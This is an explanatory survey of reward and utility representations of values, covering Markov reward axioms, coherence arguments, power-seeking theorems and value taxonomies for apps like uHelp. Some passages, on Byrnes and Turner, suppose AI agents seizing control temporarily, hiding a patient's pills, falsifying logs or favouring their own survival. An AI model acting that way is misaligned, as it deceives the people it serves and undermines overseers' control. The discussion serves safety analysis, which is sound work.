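Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent, whatever the environment. For preferences between lotteries over histories, they prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. A version of the theorem also exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

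*Completeness* requires every pair to be compared, so no reward can represent a cautious ranking that leaves Hidden and Refused uncompared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that rewards can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. *Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences.

*Independence* is the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. A preference for fairness can violate it. Suppose the robot can help only one person, and helping A is exactly as good as helping B. By independence, tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing A, but many people would say the toss is fairer. Sen's comprehensive outcomes can resolve this conflict. If the history includes the toss, "A won the toss" and "the robot chose A" are different histories, and we can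 rank one above the other.

*Continuity* requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as good as the middling one. This excludes absolute priorities. If honesty always comes before the quality of lunch, a nicer meal can't justify even a one-in-a-billion risk of deceiving the patient. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops this axiom and represents such preferences by a list of rewards in order of priority. It shows that the best policies keep many of the useful properties they have with a single reward.

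The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is about putting the same step t in front of two histories. The step may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse it. In terms of the utility u of a history h, this means

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

A preference for taking turns violates this axiom. If the plan starts by helping A, "help B" is the better continuation, and vice versa. To represent this reversal, one factor would have to be negative.

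The factor can differ from step to step. For instance, if the patient moves out, the robot's actions at home no longer affect the patient's safety, so γ(t) is 0 for that step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, under which every factor is 1.

### Several values, risk and lost options

The axioms are hard to apply to a particular value, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study some common kinds of task directly. They require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training often fails to find the best policy. If only the best policy mattered, and it picked one fixed action in each state, we could simply give +1 for that action and −1 for the others.

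Suppose each value has its own Markov reward and we want to combine them into one. Skalse and Abate prove that this works only for a weighted sum. For example, let the robot help A with probability p each day and B otherwise. If we care most about whoever gets less help, p = ½ is better than p = 0 or p = 1. But if a day helping A scores a and a day helping B scores b, the expected score per day is pa + (1 − p)b. This always lies between a and b, so p = ½ can't score higher than both p = 0 and p = 1.

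The theorem also excludes counting how many values meet a threshold, maximising one value subject to a minimum for another and, more surprisingly, giving one value strict priority over another. Policies can include probabilities, so two of them can differ in safety by an arbitrarily small amount. However large the weight on safety, a gain in autonomy can therefore outweigh a small enough loss of safety. A very large weight does produce strict priority when the number of plans is finite.

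*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives each value its own reward and each agent a set of weights. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that weighting the rewards in this way is the only option if the combined preference must also come from a Markov reward. A carer who always puts safety first doesn't fit that model exactly.

Attitudes to risk are another problem. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected total, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. Economists usually handle this by transforming the total, for example by taking its square root, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this when γ is at least 0.5, because if two rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same way, their totals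 differ only in scale and by a constant. Adding memory solves the problem, since the state can then record the total so far and each step's reward can be the increase in that total's square root.

Memory doesn't solve every problem with risk. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the designer subtracts a large penalty for variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and recommend recording the first reward. Scores on single steps can then express the right choice, but no amount of memory lets them express the whole ranking, because the ranking violates independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 1, but an even chance of either is worth 0.5 − 4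 × 0.25 = −0.5. The even chance is therefore ranked below a certain 0, even though it only replaces half the chance of 0 with a chance of something better.

Some values depend on what could happen as well as on what does. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Autonomy can be a value of this kind if it requires that the patient can always call for help. A designer who knows the home can write a reward that penalises every state in which the patient can't reach a call button. But being in the bedroom is fine in a home with a button by the bed and not in one without, so no single reward works in every home. Recording the history doesn't solve this, because a patient who never calls for help may leave exactly the same history in both homes.

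## Does a preference over whole histories rule any behaviour out?

A ranking of whole histories can express values that scores on single steps miss, such as taking turns. But if we allow every such ranking, anything an agent does is optimal under at least one of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed this in 2018 with a simple construction. For any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every history so far, a complete history scores 1 if each of its actions is the one the policy would have picked at that point, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy always scores 1, the maximum, so the policy maximises the expected score.

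Suppose the home-care robot only waves its arm. At each of three steps it could wave, offer the pill or hide it, so there are 27 possible sequences of actions. If "wave, wave, wave" scores 1 and the other 26 score 0, the robot gets the maximum score even though the patient never gets the pill. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, applied the same scoring method to humanity on the podcast AXRP (2021). If the score is 1 when history turns out exactly as it did and 0 otherwise, humanity maximises it, though Turner considers this a poor way to describe what people want.

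Shah's original version gave the agent a point for every step that matched the policy. This scoring can fail if the agent can affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for three waves, but charging it first would allow ten. Waving straight away earns three points, while charging earns nothing for one step and then ten points, so waving straight away is not the best policy. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem. The example also shows the difference between a robot that just waves and one that wants as much waving as possible, which would have a reason to protect its power supply.

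Some scores have no policy that maximises them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a case in which an agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper therefore requires the score to be continuous, so that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same score. This excludes some preferences but no behaviour, because every policy still maximises some continuous score. One such score is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of steps before the agent first departs from the policy, or 1 if it never does.

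### Coherence depends on what counts as an outcome

Shah was replying to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, someone can offer it a series of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky therefore expects very capable agents to look consistent, that is, to act as if they maximise the expected value of some utility function. Shah objects that everything acts that way, including the waving robot.

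Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) largely sides with Shah. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are about hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's argument is about behaviour over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo considers both states and histories.

The test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This is consistent if the traveller's preferences are over whole histories, because they may like the round trip. If the preferences are over states, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started, which looks inconsistent if they could have stayed put.

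Ranking states therefore rules out some behaviour, but Ngo argues that it also rules out sensible aims. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No single state is enough to tell whether this has happened, because the records of earlier years may be missing or false. In an example Ngo credits to Shah, a musician wants to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing that they have played the rest.

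Strictly speaking, the traveller also never returns to the same state. They are older, have new memories and may be sunburnt, so each trip was a choice between different outcomes, and no series of choices can prove that the preferences behind it are inconsistent. We could ignore the sunburn and count only what people usually care about, but no theorem forbids an agent from caring about sunburn. No theorem forbids it from changing its utility function along the way either, although Ngo expects very capable agents to keep theirs. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour in the real world. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stands by the broad argument.)

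The point about sunburn is less of a problem in a formal model, because the modeller decides what a state records. If a robot's states record only whether the patient has swallowed the pill and who decided, the robot can return to exactly the same state. So whether a loop is inconsistent depends on which features the model includes.

A preference over histories can also be refuted if we can ask about it. Suppose a carer reads full descriptions of three lunches and prefers Accepted to Hidden, Hidden to Refused, and Refused to Accepted. No score can represent those answers, even one that scores whole histories. Shah agrees that the idea of a utility function has content if we know how a system would choose in hypothetical cases. The difficulty arises when we only watch what an agent does, because it lives through one history.

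### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, distinguishes preferences purely about future states from every other kind. An agent with purely future-state preferences compares courses of action only by how the world will be after it has finished acting, and usually long after. Any other preference can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up eating, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run, since the payments then buy something they value.

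Byrnes first called the other kind "preferences over trajectories", but switched to "other kinds of preferences" after the first name confused commenters. The new name is clumsier but more accurate, since a preference about the future also ranks histories.

Byrnes mainly wants to describe an AI system that lets people switch it off. The preference "people will end up in control" is about a future state, so a system could satisfy it by taking control away and returning it later. The preference "people will remain in control" rules out that plan. Similarly, a care robot whose only preference is that the patient be in charge next month could hide pills until then. Byrnes suggests building agents that score each plan on both kinds of preference. Byrnes had believed that earlier research considered only future states, until a commenter pointed to papers that define utility or reward over histories.

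Another commenter objected that states contain records. If a logbook lists everything that happens, then a preference about what the logbook will contain next year is in effect a preference about the whole history. Byrnes answered that the agent will tamper with the logbook if it can, and that if nobody can, we might as well say the agent has a preference over histories. The commenter thought the real world contains too many records for anyone to falsify them all consistently. That may be true of the world as a whole, but a care robot's record of a lunch could be a single line in a file, which would be easier to falsify.

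The same commenter noted that the distinction depends on the length of a time step. Someone planning a school day can treat a lesson as one state, while someone planning the lesson has to divide it into many. This is correct, so we can only classify a preference relative to a model.

The distinction still helps predict behaviour. If an agent is good at getting what it wants and cares only about the world ten years from now, Byrnes expects it to seek power, whichever future it prefers. He expects this tendency to be much weaker in an agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and absent in one that cares only about what it is doing right now.

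### Turner's comparison

Turner studied the same tendency mathematically, for utility functions that depend on different parts of a history. In one example, an agent sees a 2 × 2-pixel black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. Turner takes any utility function, reassigns its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting functions favour staying alive.

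| What utility depends on | Outcomes if it dies | Outcomes if it survives | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | half |
| Final state | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| Observations only | 1 | 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) | all but one in 4⁴⁹ + 1 |

(The shares ignore ties.) If only observations matter, dying leads to a single outcome, because the agent sees the same thing whatever it does afterwards. That outcome is very unlikely to have the highest value. If actions matter too, a dead agent's actions still produce 4⁴⁹ different histories even though they have no effect, so dying and surviving are equally likely to lead to the best one. The best behaviour then looks like random twitching.

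(The 16 in the table is Turner's figure. If the agent has to flip exactly one pixel per step, it can reach only half of the 16 pictures after 50 steps, because the number of black pixels is then always even or always odd. The share would be 8/9, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Agents can therefore tend to keep their options open even when their preferences aren't over states. The tendency is strongest for utility over observation histories, which is a kind of preference over histories. But it disappears if each observation includes the agent's last action, much as a ranking of states can reproduce a ban on lying once actions are written into the states.

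Turner still considers the theorems correct but now thinks they have little practical relevance to AI safety, because real systems don't follow optimal policies and a training reward isn't the same as a goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. Its result requires only that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The result doesn't apply to a robot that waves regardless of its parameters, because changing them can't redirect it.

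### Restricting the orderings

One response to Shah is to allow only utility functions over states, and to keep any log of the agent's actions out of the states. If waving leaves no trace, no such function makes waving better than standing still. But a function that gives every state the same value makes them equally good, so the waving robot still counts as a maximiser. We also have to exclude complete indifference, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) does by giving uniform utility functions a probability of zero. Together, the two restrictions rule out some behaviour. But we can then no longer represent the author's wish for readers every year or the rule against hiding a pill after a refusal, unless the state records what they depend on.

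Another commenter would keep preferences over histories but require them to be consistent across durations. If an agent prefers an hour in state A to an hour in state B, it should also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This requirement blocks Shah's construction, but it also excludes a person who prefers an hour of dinner to an hour of reading but would rather read for ten hours than eat for ten hours.

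*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a model in which the agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations. This amounts to giving a history τ with observations xₜ the utility u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ). Because the sum scores each observation separately, it can't express a preference for taking turns without added memory.

### Preferring simple orderings

We could treat complicated utility functions as unlikely instead of forbidding any. A comment on the LessWrong page *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies* argues that if we recast a rule-based policy as a criterion over histories of the universe, its description would probably be about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ long. That estimate is far too high for any policy that a computer can run. Describing Shah's score takes only the policy's program, plus instructions for finding the agent's actions in the history and comparing them with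 the program's output. For the waving robot, the whole criterion is "every action is a wave". A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't rule out the robot, and most of the policies it does rule out are ones that no physical agent could carry out.

Simplicity is more useful for comparing explanations of behaviour. The goal "win the game" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves, and it also lets us predict what the program will do in new positions. The preference "wave at every step" is no shorter than the policy it is supposed to explain.

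MacDermott and colleagues measure a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is optimising a given utility function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that such definitions are too permissive unless we qualify them. For example, a stone that can't move does as well at getting cheese as anything in its position could. MacDermott and colleagues' measure may already exclude the stone, because it gives a score of zero for any goal that a system can't affect.

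Simplicity also came up in a 2025 exchange between Byrnes and a critic who believes that capable AI systems will maximise utility over histories. The critic assumes that simple utility functions are more likely and that utility depends on what happens in the environment. Byrnes replied that we can turn any set of desires into a utility function, so the term implies nothing about behaviour until we add constraints.

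The critic accepted that an agent could want people to remain in control, but asked for the actual function. Without one, people can easily imagine a different trade-off in each case and not notice that the trade-offs are incompatible. A function with all the desired properties might also be so complex that a system would be unlikely to learn it. Byrnes agreed that nobody had proposed such a function. The critic's demand is reasonable, and a better test than simplicity alone, because a written function commits its author to predictions.

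### Appealing to training

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that training would eliminate a preference for going in circles, because training rewards later results and circles waste resources. Byrnes considers this a good argument but points out that it relies on a fact about training as well as the theorems. We need a separate reason to think an agent cares about outcomes before we can predict that it will pursue them efficiently. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments put pressure on agents to become more goal-directed.

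Byrnes illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers who trade in a pretend stock market and only want the prices to show funny numbers, so they leave many easy profits untaken. Another commenter replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and more consistent traders would then set the prices. That is plausible for a market, where traders who lose money lose influence, but a robot that waves its arm all day loses influence only if someone replaces it.

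### Building the ordering from named values

A modeller can also list in advance the values and the features that count towards each, and allow only orderings that depend on those features. In a small example of this kind that Turner analysed, an agent can go left, where there are two end points and the only shape is a triangle, or right, where there are three end points and the shapes are a circle and a star. If every end point can have its own utility, Turner's theorem guarantees that at least half of the reassigned utility functions favour going right. If utility depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

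Other features can remove the guarantee. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, and the left path leads to (−1, −1) while the right path leads to (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, even if we swap the weights. We can therefore make definite predictions once we choose the features, but the predictions depend on that choice.

Suppose the home-care robot's values are safety and autonomy, grounded as in the first section, and the patient will accept the pill if the robot offers it. Offering is then better for safety than waving and no worse for autonomy. This rules out waving whatever the robot's priorities are, as long as doing better on one value and no worse on the other counts as an improvement overall. If the patient is certain to refuse, we need to know the robot's priorities, as with the two carers.

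The named values can include rules about histories, so this approach can keep the ban on hiding a pill after a refusal. But the approach only works if the list of values is fixed before we see what the robot does. Otherwise, someone could add "activity" to the list, measure it by how often the arm moves, and count the waving robot as a success. They could get the same result by changing the features of an existing value, for example by claiming that a moving arm makes the patient safer.

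## How is an abstract value tied to something measurable?

To reject the claim that a moving arm makes a patient safer, we need an explicit account of what safety depends on. Several models provide one by breaking a value into more specific parts until we can measure each part. People who disagree can then find the step they disagree about, and a program can compare the options.

### Breaking a value into aspects

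In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues develop such a model for software agents that have to justify their decisions. They represent a value as a *perspective*, which ranks outcomes from one point of view, such as safety or comfort. The ranking is a *preorder*, their term for what the first section called a partial order, so it may leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared. An agent's overall preference is also a perspective.

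Their example is buying a house. Each house has *attributes* (features) such as price, size and neighbourhood. An attribute doesn't rank anything until someone orders its possible values, and there can be more than one sensible order. The paper orders neighbourhoods in two ways:

- by centrality: downtown ≻ village ≻ suburb
- by quietness: village ≻ suburb ≻ downtown

Perspectives are connected by *influence*. If perspective p positively influences perspective q, written p ↑ q, an outcome that is better from p tends to be better from q. If p negatively influences q, written p ↓ q, the outcome tends to be worse from q. For example, size positively influences comfort. These rules have exceptions, so someone can accept that one house is bigger and that size generally adds to comfort, and still argue that this house is less comfortable.

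One buyer, α, wants low costs, fun and comfort. For α, fun means a central location, because it makes going out with friends more likely, and comfort means quiet and space. The other buyer, β, has just won the lottery and doesn't care about costs. For β, fun means being close to nature, and comfort also includes parking.

Both buyers judge fun by the same attribute, the neighbourhood, but they order its values differently, so a grounding needs an ordering as well as features. The direction of the ordering is easy to get wrong. In the paper, the perspective of costs ranks the more expensive house higher, and a negative influence (↓) on α's preference then reverses the order. With ↑ instead, α would prefer the most expensive house.

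Breaking values down takes less work than using Atkinson and Bench-Capon's function δ, which labels each move between states as promoting or demoting a value. With 10 values and 1,000 states, δ needs 10 × 1,000² = 10 million labels. A perspective provides these labels automatically, because a move promotes the value if the new state ranks higher. Breaking values down also lets agents discuss their disagreements. With δ, two agents who disagree about fun can only point out that their labels differ, whereas with perspectives, β can object that downtown is noisy, or that α has equated costs with the purchase price and forgotten about heating and maintenance.

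Van der Weide and colleagues then let α choose between staying put and moving:

| | Neighbourhood | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current house | suburb | 60 m² | $0 |
| House downtown | downtown | 50 m² | $220,000 |
| House in a village | village | 100 m² | $190,000 |

The house downtown is more fun, but the current house is cheaper and quieter. Because α ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort, the argument from costs outweighs the argument from fun, and α prefers to stay.

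But α would never buy anything by this method. Staying costs nothing, so the argument from costs would defeat every argument for moving, even to a large downtown house for a dollar. Van der Weide and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a house in the suburbs beats one downtown because it is $1 cheaper, and suggest adding distances between attribute values. The problem comes from giving costs strict priority over fun, not from the grounding of costs, since a lower price is better for costs.

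### From a value to a design requirement

Engineers face the same task when a product has to respect a value. In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed that they draw up a *values hierarchy* with three layers: values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which van de Poel applied it to housing for laying hens:

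- **Value**: animal welfare
- **Norms**: hens should have enough living space and nests to lay in
- **Requirements for living space**: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area

Each layer makes the one above it more specific and gives the reason for the one below. The 450 cm² are required to provide living space, which is required for the sake of welfare. The lower layers cannot be logically deduced from the higher ones. "Enough living space" does not imply exactly 450 cm², and other figures might be just as defensible. Van de Poel judges a specification by whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are sufficient.

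The figures for living space match the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/166/EEC* (1988), which set minimum standards for battery cages. An area of 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The directive also required 10 cm of feed trough per hen and limited the slope of the floor, but it didn't require nests, perches or litter. A cage could therefore meet every requirement while failing one of the two norms above.

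For housing without cages, *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) required a nest for every seven hens, 15 cm of perch and 250 cm² of litter per hen, and no more than nine hens per square metre. That limit gives each hen about 1,111 cm², two and a half times the earlier figure. Both directives set minimum standards for the protection of laying hens, but a producer who met the earlier one could be far from meeting the 1999 one.

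The Council of the European Communities also had an economic reason for setting common standards earlier, because differences between national laws could distort competition in the egg market. The figure of 450 cm² may therefore be a compromise between welfare and other aims. If we put it under "animal welfare" in a hierarchy and forget where it came from, we may mistake the compromise for a measure of welfare.

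The Delft Design for Values Institute's article also criticises the hierarchy for leaving out a layer, in which designers decide what they take the value to mean before choosing norms. For instance, animal welfare could mean that hens can do what they would do in natural circumstances, or that they feel well, which we might measure by their stress levels. The article's own example, from the ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, is privacy in a hospital's record system. Designers may take privacy to mean that only authorised staff can see each part of a record. If privacy instead means control over information about oneself, the system should by default give access only to the patient. The disagreement between α and β about fun also belongs in this layer.

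A requirement can also fail because it applies to only part of what matters. People at the lecture discussed efficient light bulbs, which improved sustainability less than expected because buyers began to use more lamps in more places. Energy use per bulb is easy to measure, but sustainability depends on total energy use.

### Value taxonomies

Osman and d’Inverno turn this kind of hierarchy into something a program can use. Their *value taxonomy* is a graph V = (N, E, I):

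- **N** is a set of nodes. A *label node* names a value or a more specific version of it, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A *property node* contains a condition that a program can check.
- **E** is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. The arrows never form a loop.
- **I** gives nodes a number for their importance, and may leave some nodes without one.

Property nodes can appear only at the bottom. A node can have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" belongs under both "social justice" and "equality". Properties usually describe states, but they can also describe actions if the language used to write them allows it.

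Importance ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative number means that someone opposes the value. To keep the numbers coherent, a parent's importance has to be an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno want the aggregate to have three properties. The order of the children shouldn't matter, a parent whose children all have the same importance should have that importance too, and making a child more important should never make the parent less important. It follows that the parent always lies between its least and most important child. They choose the plain average:

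I(parent) = (sum of the children's importance) ÷ (number of children)

They developed the model with uHelp, the app for everyday help from the first section. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, break its value of fairness down as follows:

- **Reciprocity**
  - Balanced give and take
    - p₁: a person's requests are in proportion to their offers of help
    - p₂: a person's requests are in proportion to the times they were chosen to help
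- **Fair treatment**
  - Balanced division of labour
    - p₃: tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers
  - Fitting reward (no property yet)

In an imagined scenario, p₂ came first. But some people offer help and are never chosen, and p₂ would stop them from asking for help themselves, so p₁ counts offers instead.

Fairness originally had only the branch for give and take, which suited the single mothers. The division of labour came in with the community that supports older people, and the single mothers then decided that they wanted it too. Each community has a *context-based taxonomy*, with the same nodes and arrows as the general one but its own importance numbers:

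| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community supporting older people | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Single mothers, after the revision | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

A community can reject a meaning of fairness by giving that meaning's properties an importance of 0. The meaning stays in the general taxonomy, where other communities can find it.

To judge behaviour e, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree sd(e, p) to which e satisfies it. They add up the results and divide by the number of properties:

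A(e, V) = (sum of I(p) · sd(e, p)) ÷ (number of property nodes)

Here e can be the behaviour of one person or of a whole community. The formula uses only property nodes, so "fitting reward" has no effect on the score, however important it is to the community.

### A property that rewards taking

The wording of p₁ and the formula for it don't match. According to the text, fairness for the single mothers means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. But Osman and d’Inverno write the property as

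p₁: requests ÷ offers > 1.

Someone who asks ten times and offers once has a ratio of 10 and satisfies this condition, while someone who asks once and offers ten times has a ratio of 0.1 and violates it. The formula for p₂ has the same problem.

The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same direction as the inequality, so this isn't just a misprinted sign. If R is the ratio of requests to offers and max R is the highest ratio we allow for, the degree is (R − 1) ÷ (max R − 1) when R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise. In the accompanying text, too, a larger ratio means more satisfaction. Yet earlier in the paper, the definition of a property node includes an example with the correct direction, in which a person offers help more often than they ask for it.

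Turning the fraction upside down would not quite correct it, because a person with five requests and five offers would then get a degree of 0 despite being perfectly balanced. At least two alternatives are better. Let r be the number of requests and o the number of offers.

- **No excess**: the degree is 1 if o ≥ r, and o ÷ r otherwise.
- **Balance**: the degree is 1 − |r − o| ÷ (r + o).

The table compares them with the printed formula, with max R set to 10.

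| Requests | Offers | Printed formula | No excess | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | undefined |

The two candidates agree about people who mostly take but not about people who mostly give. The single mothers had no complaint about generous members, so "no excess" fits their concern better. But "balanced give and take", the label in the taxonomy, suggests the other formula. (Both candidates range from 0 to 1, which is also what the alignment score assumes. The printed formula ranges from −1 to 1.)

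p₁ can also mislead when we apply it to a whole community. Suppose five members make ten requests each and never offer help, while five others make ten offers each and never ask. The totals are 50 requests and 50 offers, so the community looks balanced, although no member gives and takes equally. The community that supports older people, which dropped p₁, could look much like this. We can avoid the problem by calculating the degree for each member and then taking the average. With "no excess", five members get 0 and five get 1, so the average is 0.5.

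### Properties with zero importance

Osman and d’Inverno illustrate the alignment score with a community that satisfies p₁ to a degree of 0.5 and p₃ to a degree of 0.9. For this example they set the importance of p₁ to 1 and that of p₃ to 0.5, instead of the single mothers' 0.8 and 0.7. The score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.95 ÷ 2 = 0.475.

The 2 in this calculation counts only p₁ and p₃. But a context-based taxonomy has the same nodes as the general one, so it still contains p₂, with an importance of 0. If we count p₂ as well, the score is

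0.95 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.317.

The paper gets 0.475 because it first removes the branches that lead only to properties of zero importance. This pruning changes the result by a third, so it isn't optional, although the paper describes it as an optional step that makes a taxonomy easier to read.

The mistake is harmless as long as we only compare ways of running a single community. Dividing by 3 instead of 2 lowers every score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. It matters when we compare communities, set a minimum score or add the score for fairness to scores for other values. Suppose the single mothers satisfy p₁ to 0.5 and p₃ to 0.9, as in the example, and the community that supports older people divides its work perfectly:

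| | Pruned | Not pruned | Divided by total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers (0.8, 0, 0.7) | 0.515 | 0.343 | 0.687 |
| Community supporting older people (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

With pruning, the community that supports older people is better aligned with its own idea of fairness. Without pruning, the single mothers are ahead.

In the last column, we divide by the sum of the importance numbers instead of the number of properties. This is what "weighted average" normally means, although Osman and d'Inverno use the term for their own formula. A property with an importance of 0 then adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so pruning it doesn't change the result. If some importance numbers are negative, we should divide by the sum of the absolute values, because the plain sum could be 0.

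Zeros also affect the importance of fairness itself. Osman and d'Inverno report that in the community supporting older people, the upper nodes inherit the importance of p₃, which is 0.9. But their algorithm calculates the averages before pruning. Reciprocity gets 0 and fair treatment gets 0.9, so fairness gets their average, 0.45. For the single mothers, the same procedure gives 0.55, while pruning first would give 0.75.

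This difference doesn't affect the alignment score, which uses only the importance of the properties. But if the community weighed fairness against another value, such as safety, fairness would count half as much, just because the general taxonomy includes a meaning of fairness that this community rejects.

Leaving the importance of p₁ and p₂ undefined doesn't work either. The algorithm fills in missing numbers from neighbouring nodes, so it would give reciprocity an importance of 0.9 and then pass this down to p₁ and p₂. The two properties the community wanted to ignore would end up as important as the one it cares about. The safest solution is to remove irrelevant nodes before calculating anything.

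Osman and d'Inverno also suggest a refinement that multiplies each property's importance by the number of paths that lead to it from the top of the graph. A property below "equal treatment" would count twice, because that node has two parents. This makes sense if the property serves two values. But the number of paths also depends on how someone drew the graph. Adding another label between fairness and p₃, alongside the existing ones, could double the weight of p₃ without anyone changing their view of fairness.

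### Testing a grounding on extreme cases

Osman and d'Inverno expect a system's users to agree on the labels while engineers write the properties, so the single mothers could approve "balanced give and take" without seeing the inequality. They can still help find the mistake. An engineer can ask them who behaves more fairly, a member who asked ten times and offered once or a member who asked once and offered ten times, and compare their answer with the scores of 1 and −0.9.

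Ordinary cases would reveal less about the printed formula. It gives 0.02 for a member with six requests and five offers, and −0.17 for one with five requests and six offers. Both numbers are close to 0, so someone who saw only these might conclude that the formula treats the two members as roughly equal, which seems reasonable.

The problem with the alignment score also shows up when a community satisfies every property completely. We would expect it to score 1, the maximum, but with the importance numbers from the worked example it gets 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 with pruning and 0.5 without. A related test is to add a property that nobody cares about and see whether the score changes.

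The formula for p₃ correctly gives a higher degree of satisfaction when tasks are divided more evenly. If Δ is the difference between the actual division of tasks and a perfectly even one, and ε is the largest acceptable difference, the degree is 1 − Δ ÷ ε as long as Δ is below ε. It is 1 when the division is perfectly even, falls to 0 at ε and becomes negative beyond that. But if all the volunteers except one leave, and the last one has to do everything, the degree is still 1, because the formula only measures how evenly the work is divided among those who remain. It also counts lending someone a few chairs as the same amount of work as standing in for them at their job, unless we give tasks different weights.

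If such cases hardly ever occurred, we could reasonably ignore them in a formula that only describes what a community already does. Ignoring them is much riskier when a program uses the formula to choose the community's rules, as in Montes and Sierra's search for the best tax norms, because a search for the highest score tends to lead to extreme cases. With the printed version of p₁, the search would favour rules that encourage requests and discourage offers. With p₃, it might favour rules that drive away all but the most willing volunteer.

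We can't always identify the right formula by testing extreme cases. A member who has offered help ten times and never asked for any gets 1 by "no excess" and 0 by "balance". Both results are defensible, because some people would consider this member exceptionally fair, while others would think the rest of the community is taking advantage of them. The engineer can't settle this mathematically and has to ask the single mothers what they meant.

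## Why does the same value need different groundings in different situations?

The same value needs different groundings when a feature that counts towards it in one situation doesn't count, or counts against it, in another. A new situation can also change what an action leads to, or how much one value matters compared with others. Neither of these changes requires a new grounding, though both are easy to mistake for one that does.

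### Facts, priorities and groundings

Suppose the home-care robot looks after two patients. One is competent, so they understand what the pill is for and can decide whether to take it. The other has advanced dementia and no longer understands what a pill is. The staff let the robot hide the pill in the food of the patient with dementia, but not in the competent patient's food. Any of these explanations would fit what the staff do:

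- **The facts differ.** For both patients, autonomy depends on whether the patient makes the decision. Offering the pill to the competent patient leads to a decision. The patient with dementia can't make one, so hiding the pill takes nothing away from them.
- **The priorities differ.** Hiding the pill is equally bad for both patients' autonomy. The staff put autonomy above safety for the competent patient, but safety above autonomy for the patient with dementia, who can't judge the risk of missing a dose.
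- **The groundings differ.** For the competent patient, autonomy depends on what they choose at lunch. For the patient with dementia, it depends on what they chose while they still could, and they once asked the staff to mix their pills into food if this ever happened.

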